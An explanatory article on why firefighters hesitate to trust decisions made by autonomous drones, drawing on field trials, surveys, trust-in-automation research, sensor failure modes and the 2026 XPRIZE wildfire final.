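# Why firefighters hesitate to trust autonomous drone decisions, and how that hesitation could be reduced

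## Drones at fires and what it means to trust one

Fire services use drones, uncrewed aircraft that carry cameras and sometimes other equipment, to see and reach parts of a fire that people on the ground cannot. Usually a remote pilot chooses where to go and what to look at, while software keeps the aircraft steady. In an autonomous drone, the software also makes some of the decisions, such as which street to search next or which warm patch to report as fire. Firefighters tend to welcome the pictures but hesitate to trust those decisions.

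### Command at a fire

One officer, the incident commander, directs all the crews and equipment at a fire and answers for the plan. The organisation under the commander grows with the fire. *Incident Management and Response* (2023), part of the National Interagency Fire Center's rules, describes the smallest class of US wildfire as having one commander and two to six firefighters, who often contain the fire within a few hours. The largest fires bring in management teams. Crews reach the commander by radio. In Ponderosa VFD's *Incident Command*, the rules of a local US fire department, the commander's call sign is "Command", and it passes to any officer who takes over the role.

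Under *Decision-making*, the National Fire Chiefs Council's (NFCC) guidance for UK services, commanders must be able to justify what they decided to do and not to do. They log critical decisions and the reasons for them, and the log may become evidence in an investigation. Commanders are expected to assess the situation, form a plan, run a quick mental check, and then act. The check covers why they chose the plan, what they expect to happen next, and whether the benefits justify the risk. Under the guidance, commanders may sometimes go straight from assessing the situation to acting, but they should then run the check as soon as possible afterwards. Both too little and too much information make a commander uncertain, so a drone can help by supplying missing information or make things worse by adding too much.

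The classic evidence on how quickly fire officers make decisions comes from *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988). The researchers interviewed 26 experienced US fire officers about difficult incidents and identified 156 points at which the officer could have acted differently. The officers made nearly four in five of these decisions in under a minute. In over 80%, they recognised the situation as a familiar type and did what normally works. The researchers found signs of officers comparing options side by side in fewer than 12%. In an account for the US Forest Service, Klein recalled that the officers at first denied making decisions at all and said they just followed procedures.

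One officer in the study had led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the seat of the fire, at the back. The water did not have the effect he expected, and the house grew very hot and very quiet. He did not understand what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the quiet and the fire's response to water did not fit an ordinary house fire. An officer who works this way may not know what to do with a machine that gives him a conclusion without the cues behind it, though this is an inference that the study did not test.

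These interviews are about forty years old and depend on memory, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern. Not every fire requires fast decisions, either. At the one week-long fire in the study, at an oil pumping station, decisions were much slower and many were made in groups. NFCC also expects senior officers at large incidents to deliberate more. The person receiving a drone's report might therefore have thirty seconds to consider it, or an afternoon.

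Rules also leave room for judgement, but people do not always use it where the rules intend. UK commanders may depart from standard procedure under set conditions, such as when life is at risk. *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures* (Butler, Bowers and colleagues, 2021) reports that 43 commanders in simulated emergencies were less likely to use their discretion in the scenario that licensed it than in the one where standard procedure was appropriate. How much initiative firefighters below command level should take is still under discussion. The inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire in London asked whether services should discourage firefighters from departing from instructions on their own initiative, and NFCC's *Ineffective decision-making by non-command personnel* (2026) sets out a response. A fire service that lets a drone pick its own search area would be doing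 so before this question is fully settled for people.

### What drones do there now

*Baptism of fire* (Gauldie, 2025) reports that more than 500 US fire departments were flying drones by mid-2025. The US Forest Service went from 734 drone flights in 2019 to over 17,000 in 2024, according to Grist's *How drones and AI are changing the way we fight wildfires*. Crews routinely use drones for mapping, finding heat, lighting controlled burns and searching for people.

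Mapping means tracing the edge of the fire as it moves, often at night. The US Federal Aviation Administration's page *UAS in Wildfire Response* lists perimeter mapping and night operations among the drone uses that the federal wildfire agencies support. At dusk, when crewed flights stop, the Forest Service launches a fixed-wing drone that can fly for eight hours.

Finding heat is probably the easiest drone job to appreciate. At a mini-mall fire in Los Angeles County, crews saw no embers in the front of the building, but a drone's thermal camera showed several hotspots there, and the crews soaked them. "We could easily have left the scene," a county firefighter told Forrest (2025), in *Automatic Response*. On wildfires, crews used to spend days feeling through burnt ground by hand. Now a supervisor can read a thermal map and send them only to the warm places. Drones also detect spot fires,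 new fires started by wind-blown embers, up to about a mile from the main fire.

For a controlled burn, the drone carries a dispenser of small plastic spheres filled with potassium permanganate. The dispenser injects each sphere with ethylene glycol just before release, and the reaction sets it alight on the ground. *Igniting the future* (Miller, 2026) describes a burn in Montana where a drone supported a crew of 30 across 700 acres, returning every 15 minutes for a fresh battery and more spheres. The officer in charge of lighting, the remote pilot and the officer in charge of keeping the fire inside its boundary stayed in constant contact. Miller puts the national total for drone ignition at 134,381 acres. Part of the appeal is that the crew stays on the ground. In 2019, a helicopter supporting a controlled fire in Texas lost power and crashed, killing a Forest Service captain (ASIS International,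 *Mapping the Blaze*).

Departments use drones to locate victims too. A false "nobody there" could cost more in this job than in any of the others.

Drones have limits at fires. The Forest Service's drones fly for about 15 minutes on average, according to Grist, and people still check their reports on the ground. In the January 2025 Los Angeles fires, winds of up to 70 mph hampered drones more than crewed aircraft. In trials that go beyond these everyday jobs, crews in Aspen, Colorado, are learning to pilot drones that drop foam. *Testing the new generation of AI-enabled fire-extinguishing drones* (Zander, 2026) leaves open how effective these drones are.

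### Flying is one thing, deciding another

The word "autonomy" covers two different abilities. Flight automation holds the aircraft in position, follows a route and avoids obstacles. Decision-making is judging that a building is empty, or choosing where to release water. A Forest Service spokesperson told Gauldie that most drones can follow pre-planned paths but most wildfire operations are still manual.

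Britton Coulson, who runs a company that flies crewed firefighting aircraft, raised a typical objection when he told Forrest that he could not safely share the air with an uncrewed helicopter "dropping [water] on fires where it thinks it should go". He has a business to protect. He also objects to an aircraft that flies its own patterns without communicating, but better station-keeping would not resolve his objection to the helicopter choosing where to drop water.

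Flying and deciding are harder to separate than they seem. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to depend on machines, defines automation as any technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. A thermal map that marks "hotspots" fits that definition, because software has selected which warm things matter. The software can get this wrong. *State-of-the-art electronic systems and decision-making architectures* (Baydemir, 2026), a review of wildfire technology, lists hot surfaces that are not on fire and smoke that degrades the camera image among the known causes of error. So a crew that uses the drone only for information may be accepting machine judgements without having agreed to.

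It helps to put the possible arrangements on one scale, according to what a person has to do before the machine acts.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before it happens. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting* (Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues) describes a NASA simulation in which ten certified drone pilots each managed four drones mapping a wildfire. When visibility fell, a software assistant recommended landing the drones, and the pilot could follow the recommendation, change it or choose something else.

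With a human on the loop, the drone acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. One example is an infrared drone that flies a preprogrammed route through smoke while a pilot watches the screen.

A fully autonomous drone would find a spot fire, choose where to drop water and drop it without human supervision. Nobody seems to use drones this way routinely. FireSwarm, a Canadian company, told Forrest that it wants drones to collect and drop water continuously, but expected that to take several years. The drones in TechSpot's *Fire departments are testing autonomous drones that fight wildfires* (2026) are meant to attack a fire before crews arrive, but they still work at firefighters' direction.

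Semi-autonomy covers much of the range between these extremes. The drone carries out tasks or proposes options, and a person makes the important decisions. One drone can also have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. In the NASA simulation, the drones followed their routes under supervision, but the pilot had to approve the response to an emergency. In a variable-autonomy design, control shifts between person and machine during the mission.

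Moving along the scale does not steadily reduce the human's work. Dulchinos and colleagues warn of "brittle" failures, in which automation that was working normally suddenly stops working when it meets conditions it wasn't designed for. Someone who has been out of the loop must then take over, and may not understand what has happened.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as an attitude. For a drone, it is a person's expectation that the drone will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is the person's behaviour in response to the drone's output, such as acting on it, checking it or ignoring it.

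Trust is an attitude, and it doesn't always determine what a commander does. In the model that Lee and See borrow from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action only if circumstances allow. A commander may trust the drone's thermal map but never look at it because both hands are busy. Another may distrust the map but follow it anyway because there is no other way to see through the smoke. A fire service that used a questionnaire to measure trust could therefore easily misjudge how commanders would behave.

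Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the drone performs in the conditions at hand. Lee and See plot a person's trust against the machine's capability, with calibrated trust on the diagonal. Above the diagonal, too much trust leads to over-reliance, which they call misuse. The person acts on the machine's output when its performance does not justify it. Below the diagonal, too little trust leads to disuse, where the person ignores or switches off a machine that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of both from other fields. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and undermined the benefit.

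A crew's trust in a drone can match the drone's average capability and still be too high or too low at most fires. Lee and See use "resolution" for how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose a drone finds nearly every hotspot on a cool night but raises false alarms all over a sunlit industrial estate. A crew that trusts it moderately in both places has poor resolution, because it trusts the drone too little on the cool night and too much at the estate. Trust can also be more or less specific to a function, which matters because good maps are little evidence that the same drone can tell whether a room is empty.

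Lee and See identify three bases on which trust should rest, and each corresponds to a question a firefighter might ask about a drone.

- **Performance** is what the machine does. How often has it found the real hotspots, and in what conditions?
- **Process** is how it works. If it flags everything above a set temperature, a hot metal roof will set it off, and a crew that knows this can discount the roof.
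- **Purpose** is why someone built it, and whether the present use falls within that intent. A drone designed to map burning vegetation may be a poor choice for finding people indoors.

Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. A crew that knows only the track record can't judge whether the first bad miss was a fluke or a sign of a more serious problem, because that requires knowing how the detection works. The review is a good way of sorting the problem, but it draws heavily on research about trust between people, and on aviation and industrial plants, so it isn't evidence about what fire crews do.

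### Why more trust is the wrong goal

A fire service that has bought a drone and finds its crews reluctant will want to raise their trust in it. The table shows what can happen when the service succeeds.

| | Crew relies on the drone | Crew ignores the drone |
|---|---|---|
| **Reliable in these conditions** | Appropriate reliance: the crew soaks hotspots that nobody could see | Disuse: the crew leaves and the building reignites |
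| **Unreliable in these conditions** | Over-reliance: the commander calls off a search because the drone missed someone in the smoke | Justified hesitation: the crew searches the building itself |

Persuasion makes crews more likely to trust the drone, whether it is right or wrong. After an impressive demonstration day, a crew might prevent a reignition in March by trusting a correct drone decision, then leave someone inside a building in June by trusting a wrong one. Only information about whether the drone is right helps in both cases.

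Lee and See suggest that people who tend to trust automation may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using, so a fire service would not necessarily do better by letting only sceptics operate its drones. They cite an experiment in which people who scored high on complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers caught 18.7%. The result fits their suggestion, but it comes from one condition of one study.

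How reliable a drone has to be depends on the job, and a little arithmetic makes this concrete. Let *p* be the chance that the drone's report is right. Compared with ignoring the report, acting on it gains *B* if it is right and loses *H* if it is wrong. Acting pays on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, which is the same as

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*).

A firefighter can sensibly act on a drone's report of a hotspot but refuse to rely on its report that a building is empty, because the consequences of a mistake are different. If the hotspot is a false alarm, two people take a short walk for nothing, while a real hotspot left alone could restart the fire. If the gain from checking a real hotspot is nine times the loss from a false alarm, the report is worth acting on whenever it has more than a one-in-ten chance of being right. Acting on a report that a building is empty spares the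 crew a dangerous search, but a mistake leaves someone inside. If that loss is 99 times the gain, the drone has to be right more than 99% of the time. These ratios are invented for illustration, and nobody will calculate them at a fire.

The table simplifies the crew's choice to obeying a report or ignoring it. Lee and See point out that reliance is often a matter of degree, and a crew can also send someone to look. That carries very little risk on a hillside the next morning, but in a burning building the person who goes to look takes on the risk that the drone was supposed to remove.

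## Finding out why a crew hesitates

Two firefighters can be equally unwilling to follow a drone's decision for different reasons. One thinks the camera will miss someone in the smoke. The other thinks the camera is excellent but expects to be blamed if she follows the drone and it is wrong. A better camera would satisfy the first firefighter and do nothing for the second. A fire service has to know why its crew hesitates before it can judge whether the hesitation is justified.

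Researchers have asked firefighters in Europe, Asia and North America versions of this question, and the answers are fairly consistent. Most want the information a drone can give them, and most want a person to keep making the important decisions. Their reasons fall into six groups: doubt about reliability, loss of control, knock-on harm, overload, unclear blame and unfamiliarity. The frequency of each reason is much less certain, because most of the studies are small and hardly any of the firefighters had worked with a drone that made its own decisions.

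### Reactions to a drone that seemed autonomous

*Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (Li, Katsiuba and colleagues, 2024) is the most realistic study. In autumn 2022, the researchers ran field trials with two volunteer fire brigades in Switzerland. Some exercises simulated a building fire and others a forest fire, and the drone communicated with people through sound, lights and a screen. Of the 95 participants, 67 were firefighters. The researchers held 50 interviews, but only about 25 were with members of the fire service, and the findings about firefighters rest on those.

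This was a Wizard of Oz trial, in which a hidden person operates a machine that the participants believe is acting by itself. The method lets researchers study how people react to a machine before anyone has built it. Here, it measured how firefighters reacted to a drone that appeared to decide for itself. Because a person made the drone's decisions, the trial could not show how often an autonomous drone would make mistakes, or whether the firefighters trusted it too much or too little.

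They preferred semi-autonomy, and they refused to use the drone as their only source of information.

Refusing to act on the drone alone does little harm when another source is close by. If the drone reports a hotspot on a roof, the commander can ask the crew on the ladder. But a drone is most useful where nobody else can see, such as a smoke-filled upper floor. There, a crew that won't act on the drone alone must either send someone in or do without the information. A firefighter who says "never the drone by itself" may be thinking only of situations like the roof, so it is worth asking about the upper floor too.

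Senior officers also saw more merit in machine decisions than lower-ranking firefighters did. This may be because officers who direct several crews at once would be glad to hand over some choices, while a wrong choice would hurt the firefighter inside the building, but the trial can't confirm that. Experience, rather than rank, might also explain the difference. Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025), in *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, surveyed 22 emergency workers in eight countries. Those with more than ten years' experience rated AI help in understanding an incident more highly, while a person's role made little difference. With only 22 people split into three experience groups, this is weak evidence that experience matters.

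The people who approve drone purchases tend to be senior. Under either explanation, they will probably underestimate how much the crews object if they ask only each other.

### Why firefighters want to keep the decision

*Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics* (Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the reasoning behind this preference. The researchers, who build swarms of simple robots that coordinate with each other, held three focus groups with 23 people from fire services. Six came from one UK service, including IT and media staff and a drone pilot. Four were firefighters from another UK service, and 13 were firefighters at a station in Spain. The researchers described four scenarios, including a swarm that maps a burning building and one that puts out a wildfire. Participants filled in the same questionnaire before and after the session.

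By the end of the session, 20 of the 23 participants rated robots as very or extremely useful for firefighting and rescue, and all but one said they were very or extremely likely to accept help from them. Fifteen chose semi-autonomy when asked how the robots should operate. More than half favoured robots for each information-gathering task, such as locating victims and mapping, but far fewer favoured them for clearing a path or rescuing people. Putting out fires was the only task that lost support during the session.

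Participants explained their reluctance with the example of a robot that opens a window. The incoming air changes how the fire moves and can make a fire that was short of oxygen grow quickly. The fire may then spread towards people who thought they were in a safe place. The robot could carry out its task perfectly and still cause this harm, because the open window affects the rest of the incident.

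Recognising windows more accurately would not help with this, because the decision depends on where the crews are, whether they have water ready and what the commander plans to do next. Firefighters use fans to push smoke out of buildings, and some of the same participants suggested that a swarm of drones could do this with their propellers. They did not object to a machine changing the airflow, but they worried about one choosing to do so when it might not know who was inside.

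The same concern explains part of Coulson's objection to sharing the air with an uncrewed helicopter. Even a well-aimed water drop is dangerous if another pilot doesn't expect it.

Some participants also feared how people would react to a failure. One said that robots could save people a thousand times, but the public would remember the one time they lost a building or a life. This participant imagined the headline: "Firefighters sit outside and do nothing while robots sacrifice and get it wrong", and thought the service would probably not accept that risk until more people understood the technology. Another participant worried about confidence within the service and expected the first failure to lose "the cause".

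If robots failed once in a thousand fires and human crews failed more often, the robots would be the better choice, but the people who chose them would still face bad headlines when one failed. Making the robots slightly more accurate wouldn't make those headlines less damaging. A chief who wants to use the drone has to be able to explain its failures in public, and needs to prepare for that before the first one.

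Participants compared robots with the imperfect information crews already work with. They described being sent to a hedge fire and finding a building alight, or hearing that nobody was trapped and then discovering that people were. Crews have learned which reports to doubt. When a crew says a drone isn't accurate enough, it would be useful to ask whether they think it would be less accurate than the emergency call.

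The focus groups have an obvious weakness. People who build swarms ran them, and both UK sessions took place in a robotics laboratory. The number of participants who thought many robots would be more useful than one or a few rose from three before the session to ten afterwards. A fire service should expect a similar shift if it asks its crew's opinion just after a supplier's presentation. The preference for semi-autonomy is more convincing because it was already the most popular choice before the session.

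But "semi-autonomous" was also the middle option of three, between full human control and full autonomy. It could describe a drone that proposes a route and waits for approval, or one that searches a whole building by itself and consults a person once. The 15 people who chose it may have disagreed about nearly every particular decision.

Khan and Neustaedter (2019), in *Exploring Drones to Assist Firefighters During Emergencies*, found a more modest wish for control. Working mostly in and around Vancouver, they interviewed eight firefighters, three of whom had used drones extensively, and twelve members of the public who had called the emergency number. They showed each person 30-second drone and phone clips of fires, accidents and other emergencies, and asked them to imagine being there.

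These firefighters were happy for the drone to do some of its own flying. They wanted it to circle the scene counter-clockwise from the address side of the building and film from heights between about 10 and 200 metres. They also asked for manual control so they could request a particular view. A crew whose only complaint is that it can't point the camera may only need a way to ask the pilot, which is much easier to provide than a new division of authority between the drone and the commander.

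Participants in the study also worried that a drone might hit someone on duty, interfere with other aircraft or be hacked, and that firefighters might neglect jobs such as sizing up the scene if a drone did most of the work. The firefighters also dreaded watching someone die on the drone's video when they could do nothing to help, a concern that fits none of the six reasons. That dread alone might lead a firefighter to avoid the screen, however well the drone works.

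### A pilot who can explain what the drone has found

In Thailand, firefighters often prefer to hear from a drone's pilot instead of directly from the drone. *Firefighting with Drone Assistance* (Boonyard, Jouffrais and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 15 firefighting professionals there about their past use of drones, the difficulties of their work and the help they would like. *Navigating Partial Automation in Firefighting with Drones*, by the same researchers, discusses trust more closely and combines those interviews with early results from focus groups and field trials.

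One Thai coordinator said that drones process their own sensor data but sometimes produce ambiguous alerts. When that happens, the team asks a human pilot to confirm what the drone has found before anyone acts. A firefighter in the field trials would "rather get a direct call from a human operator" than an automated message that might leave out something crucial.

Suppose the drone reports heat on the second floor. The heat might come from a person, a boiler or fire behind a wall, and the commander would respond differently to each. A pilot can look at the picture again, move the drone to another window and say how sure he is. He can also pass on the cues as well as the conclusion, which suits the way experienced fire officers work, at least as Klein and colleagues described it.

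However, a pilot who sees only the alert the drone has already sent adds no information by passing it on, and a confident voice may make a weak report sound stronger. The firefighters' preference for a pilot makes most sense if the pilot can see the live picture and knows the drone's usual mistakes. They may also have preferred the arrangement they knew, because drones normally have a pilot and most of the firefighters have to imagine a drone that reports for itself.

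A crew may also be right to hesitate if its department has bought an unsuitable drone. In the Thai study, Boonyard and colleagues point out that fire departments often choose drones based on what is available instead of what crews need, and that the problem is worse where money is short. Their participants wanted departments to share equipment.

Even a clear and correct message can be unwelcome when the commander already has too many. One firefighter interviewed for *Voices of First Responders* (2023), a study by the US standards institute NIST, described running an incident while carrying three radios and two mobile phones. He could not process it all when someone was talking to him. The firefighters in Khan and Neustaedter's study expected that two-way audio through a drone would overload them and thought they would rarely use it, but they still wanted it to be available. The Swiss trials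 produced a similar complaint about spoken instructions. A fire service could easily mistake this overload for doubt about the drone's accuracy, because in both cases the commander stops listening.

### Why surveys give such different answers

NIST also ran by far the largest survey, interviewing 193 first responders and then collecting 7,182 questionnaires from fire, ambulance, police and emergency call staff across the United States. Respondents chose from a list of technologies, many of them futuristic, those that would be useful in their day-to-day work. Fewer than 10% of the fire-service respondents chose robots. The only futuristic item that more than half of them chose was a single login for all their computer systems.

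This need not contradict the focus groups, in which 20 of 23 people were enthusiastic about robots, because the two studies asked different questions. Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues asked how useful robots could be in the future, and their participants had agreed to spend a session discussing robots. NIST asked about an ordinary working day, in a survey about communication technology. On most days a firefighter needs a working radio more than a robot, and three-quarters of the fire-service respondents had trouble with their radios' coverage and price at least sometimes. Someone can believe that a robot would be valuable at a chemical fire and still leave it off a list of everyday needs.

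So we can learn little about trust from the NIST figure, and nothing specific about drones. It does show where a crew will rank a new drone among its priorities. One firefighter told the interviewers that the existing equipment should work better before anyone added "all this extra new stuff". A crew that agrees may think the money for the drone should have gone on radios, and evidence that the drone is accurate is unlikely to change its mind.

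Two more recent surveys deal more directly with trust. Ruan and colleagues asked their 22 emergency workers how accurate a robot's "semantic information" would have to be. The term refers to the labels that software attaches to what the sensors detect, such as "victim" or "gas tank". The 20 who gave a figure wanted, on average, 74.6% accuracy before they would trust the labels, but only 67.8% before they would find them useful. Most of them, then, would make some use of information they didn't fully trust, as firefighters already do with emergency calls.

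Using 75% as a pass mark would be a mistake because, by the earlier arithmetic, a report that is right three times in four is reliable enough to justify checking a hotspot but not leaving a building unsearched. A single accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed victims. Software that labels every heap of clothing a victim could have the same accuracy as software that misses real victims.

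The two people who refused to give a figure arguably gave the best answers. One would accept any level of accuracy as long as the crew knew what it was. The other said that it depended on the job, but that the sensors should do better than human senses. Ruan and colleagues found their participants through professional contacts, and most already had positive attitudes to robots in general.

The newest survey concerns self-driving ambulances. In *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) asked 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, to imagine riding in the ambulance as its crew, first in ordinary driving and then on an emergency run. For the emergency run, the staff trusted the vehicle less, felt more anxious, were less willing to ride in it and expected less benefit to safety.

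In their comments, 19 of the 34 expressed distrust or anxiety. Ten mentioned the demands of emergency driving, such as unpredictable drivers nearby and the need for human judgement, and nine doubted that the system could recognise what was happening and respond properly. Only one of them had ever ridden in a highly automated vehicle. Everyone answered the question about ordinary driving first, which may have encouraged them to draw a contrast.

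An ambulance on a road differs greatly from a drone over a fire, but the result suggests that where a service asks crews about trust can affect their answers. A crew that says it trusts the drone on a quiet training ground may trust it less at a fire, and that could be reasonable if the drone also performs worse in smoke and wind.

The Japanese respondents also raised the question of blame. More than half of them held the ambulance's crew chiefly responsible for a crash, although nobody on board would have been driving, and one said they would not use the system if the driver could be held responsible. In firefighting, *Accountability in Autonomous Drone-Based Firefighting* (Katsiuba, Boos and colleagues, 2025) found substantial uncertainty about accountability in two field trials with drones.

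### Attitudes towards machines that few crews have used

Apart from the large NIST survey, these attitude studies covered fewer than 130 people from emergency services in total, some of whom were not firefighters. Many had volunteered to talk about robots or drones, so the studies probably missed firefighters with no interest in the subject. The Swiss brigades were made up of volunteer firefighters. If they have less time to train than full-time crews, unfamiliarity may matter more to them.

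Nearly all the evidence also comes from what people say, so it is more relevant to trust than to reliance. These studies can't show how often the two would differ at a real fire.

Crews are only now beginning to see truly autonomous drones. DroneXL (2026) describes a field test on July 15, 2026, in which staff from Cal Fire, California's state fire agency, examined autonomous firefighting drones made by Seneca. Each drone weighs about 400 pounds and carries roughly 20 gallons of water. Deputy Chief Jack Worden, who leads the work, said the aim was to take some of the weight off firefighters' backs. Worden speaks as a manager, and the opinions of the firefighters who now carry the pumps, after a season of working with the drones, would be more useful than most of the interviews described here.

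Some of the older answers may also be out of date, because software has improved a great deal since 2019 and 2020. Doubts about whether a machine could recognise a casualty, for example, may have been more justified then than they are now. The objections about the window and the headline are less dated, because neither depends on the software being poor.

### Questions to ask a crew

A fire service can ask its own crew about each of the six reasons, because the crew may not share the concerns of two Swiss brigades or a station in Spain.

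| Reason | Question for the crew | Who heard it from firefighters |
|---|---|---|
| **Doubt about reliability** | What mistake do you expect the drone to make, and in what conditions? | Boonyard and colleagues; Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues |
| **Loss of control** | Which decisions could it make without asking you, and when would you want to stop it? | Li and colleagues; Khan and Neustaedter |
| **Knock-on harm** | If it did its own task perfectly, who could still get hurt? | Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues |
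| **Overload** | Who should receive its reports, and what would that person have to stop doing? | NIST; Khan and Neustaedter |
| **Unclear blame** | Who answers for it if you follow the drone and it is wrong? What if you ignore it and it was right? | Yamazoe and Yamaguchi; Katsiuba and colleagues |
| **Unfamiliarity** | What have you seen this drone do yourself, and what have you only heard about? | Li and colleagues; Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues |

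Firefighters often give more than one reason for hesitating, and the first one they mention may not be the most important. It is easier to say in front of colleagues that a drone is unreliable than to admit being afraid of getting the blame. One way to separate these reasons is to ask the firefighter to suppose that the drone's reports were always right. If the objection disappears, it was about reliability, and testing can help. If it remains, the service should look at the other reasons, and may find that the drone needs no technical improvement.

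Questions to the crew should name a particular decision. Firefighters asked "Would you trust an autonomous drone?" could picture anything from a flying camera to a machine that commands the fire response. They can answer "Would you let it choose which side of the building to search first?" from experience, and may well answer differently if asked whether they would let it declare a room empty.

It also makes sense to question the ranks separately, because Li and colleagues found a difference between them and because a junior firefighter may not contradict a chief who has just bought the drone. Asking before and after any demonstration would show how much the demonstration changed the crew's opinion.

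Unfamiliarity affects all the other answers, because someone who has never worked with the drone can only guess at its mistakes or at how distracting its reports would be. It is still reasonable to be wary of an unknown machine in a burning building, and a commander in the Swiss trials asked for repeated practice. But the service should treat these early answers as predictions and ask again once the crew has used the drone.

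The predictions are still useful, especially the specific ones. If several firefighters expect the drone to miss a casualty lying behind furniture, the service can put a dummy behind a sofa in a smoke-filled room of a training building and check whether the drone detects it.

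## Testing whether the drone is reliable enough

Testing a drone with one dummy behind a sofa may reveal that it can miss a casualty there, but not how often it would. The crew can also predict only the mistakes it has thought of. To find out whether doubts about the drone's reliability are justified, a fire service has to know how drones fail at fires, then run enough tests in bad enough conditions to see how often this one fails.

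### How drones go wrong at fires

A thermal camera measures infrared radiation, and software infers from the pattern whether something is burning. In their review of wildfire technology, Acar and Baydemir list things that can produce the same hot patch on a thermal image: flame, smouldering plants, sun-heated rock, bare soil, asphalt, metal debris, vehicle exhaust and ash. Two objects at the same temperature can also look different in the image if they are made of different materials, and bare metal can reflect flames that are somewhere else.

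Thermal cameras work poorly on the worst days for wildfire. Once the air and ground are hotter than 40 or 50°C, a small fire stands out less from its background, a problem engineers call thermal crossover. A drone that flags everything above a set temperature may then flag large areas of hot ground. Raising the threshold to stop these false alarms makes the drone start to miss small fires.

The review covers only wildfire, but something similar could happen indoors. In a room some way from the fire, the walls may be about as warm as a casualty's skin, making the person hard to pick out. Ordinary window glass also blocks the infrared wavelengths that most thermal cameras use, so a drone outside a closed window detects heat from the glass rather than from the room.

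Software can better tell a fire from a hot rock if it follows the hot patch over time, because a rock stays where it is, while a flame flickers, grows, gives off smoke and moves with the wind. Acar and Baydemir report that adding ordinary images to thermal ones cuts false alarms by 40–60%. If the thermal camera alone raised 50 false alarms in an afternoon, the crew would still get 20 to 30 with both cameras. The ordinary camera helps least at night and in thick smoke, so a service shouldn't count on the same improvement in those conditions.

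Thermal cameras can see through smoke that completely blocks an ordinary camera's view, but smoke and ash still weaken and blur the signal. Temperature readings are off by about 2°C in ideal conditions and by 5°C or more in smoky or humid air, and shimmering hot gas can look like movement.

A drone's electronics produce heat, and the sun, the rising plume and the flames add more. An overheated processor slows down, so a drone that analyses pictures quickly on a cool morning may do so more slowly near the fire. Wind makes the motors work harder and drains the battery. In the NASA simulation, Dulchinos and colleagues gave pilots one scenario in which a single drone's battery ran down abnormally fast and another in which the weather reduced visibility for all four drones. A spare drone can replace one with a failing battery, but it doesn't help much when poor visibility affects every drone.

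A large fire can degrade the mobile network, local relay stations and satellite positioning at once. If the radio link fails, the commander stops receiving reports and can easily mistake the silence for "nothing found". If positioning fails, the drone may detect a hotspot correctly but mark it on the wrong slope.

Sensors also change with age. Acar and Baydemir cite year-long measurements in which gas sensors' baseline readings varied by 26–41%, compared with about 1% over short periods. Thermal cameras drift too, and ash collects on their lenses. A drone that passed its tests in spring may need retesting by the end of the fire season.

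Missing training data is probably the hardest problem to anticipate. Software learns to recognise fire or people from example pictures, and it tends to do worst on things missing from those pictures. Smoke-detection software confuses smoke with fog, steam and low-contrast cloud. Software trained on pine forest may do badly over grassland, and software trained on pictures of standing adults may not recognise a child under a blanket. The supplier may not know which examples are missing, but firefighters who have found casualties in cupboards and under beds are well placed to suggest some.

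Published accuracy scores don't establish whether a drone is reliable enough. Acar and Baydemir give scores of 0.82 to 0.90, out of 1, for YOLO, a family of fast image detectors common on drones. Some of the versions they discuss date from 2018 to 2022, so the scores are better treated as a historical record than as a guide to drones on sale now. The score combines how many labelled objects the software finds in a set of pictures with how many of its detections are right. Because somebody chose those pictures, the score doesn't measure the share of real fires that a drone would find.

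Claims of "real time" detection need the same caution. The YOLO detectors process a picture in 15 to 35 milliseconds, but an alert can take tens of seconds to reach a person.

### The XPRIZE Wildfire final

Perhaps the hardest public test of autonomous firefighting drones so far was the final of an XPRIZE contest, held near Nenana, Alaska, in June 2026. XPRIZE is a non-profit that offers prizes for solving difficult problems. According to its *Finals Testing Recap* (2026), each team had to monitor 1,000 square kilometres for eight hours and put out up to three small controlled fires without human intervention. The system had to find and extinguish each fire within ten minutes of ignition, and ignore decoys such as barbecues and campfires.

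Mouallem gives an eyewitness account in *How to win an XPRIZE*. This part of the contest began with 29 teams, and XPRIZE field-tested 13 systems in the semifinals. Several finalists withdrew before flying, including FireSwarm, which hopes to have drones drop water continuously. One team had to improvise after US aviation regulators did not approve its water capsule, and another had to postpone because crucial equipment had not arrived.

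The three remaining teams looked for fires in different ways. Dryad Networks used gas sensors on the ground to detect smouldering before flames appeared, then sent a drone with an infrared camera to check. AURA Foresight watched for smoke with cameras on raised platforms and sent a drone to tell real fires from decoys. Anduril, a large US defence company, combined a sensor tower with several aircraft. It missed its first two test fires, and Mouallem describes the company struggling to reconcile what its different machines detected.

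No team won the grand prize, which XPRIZE's *Fighting Fire with Innovation* had listed at $3.5 million. The judges instead split $2.5 million among the three teams for "distinct breakthroughs", according to an announcement on the website of MyRadar (2026), a weather company that won an award in another part of the contest.

Demonstrations and awards don't establish how often a drone misses fires, though headlines about them could easily give a fire chief a rosier impression. Dryad Networks (2026) announced that it had demonstrated autonomous detection and suppression in Alaska. Attwood (2026) reports in *Award for Bristol drones that target wildfires with autonomous response* that a University of Bristol drone swarm won $500,000. Before relying on one of these systems, the chief would need to know how many fires it had a chance to find, how many it found and how many decoys it attacked.

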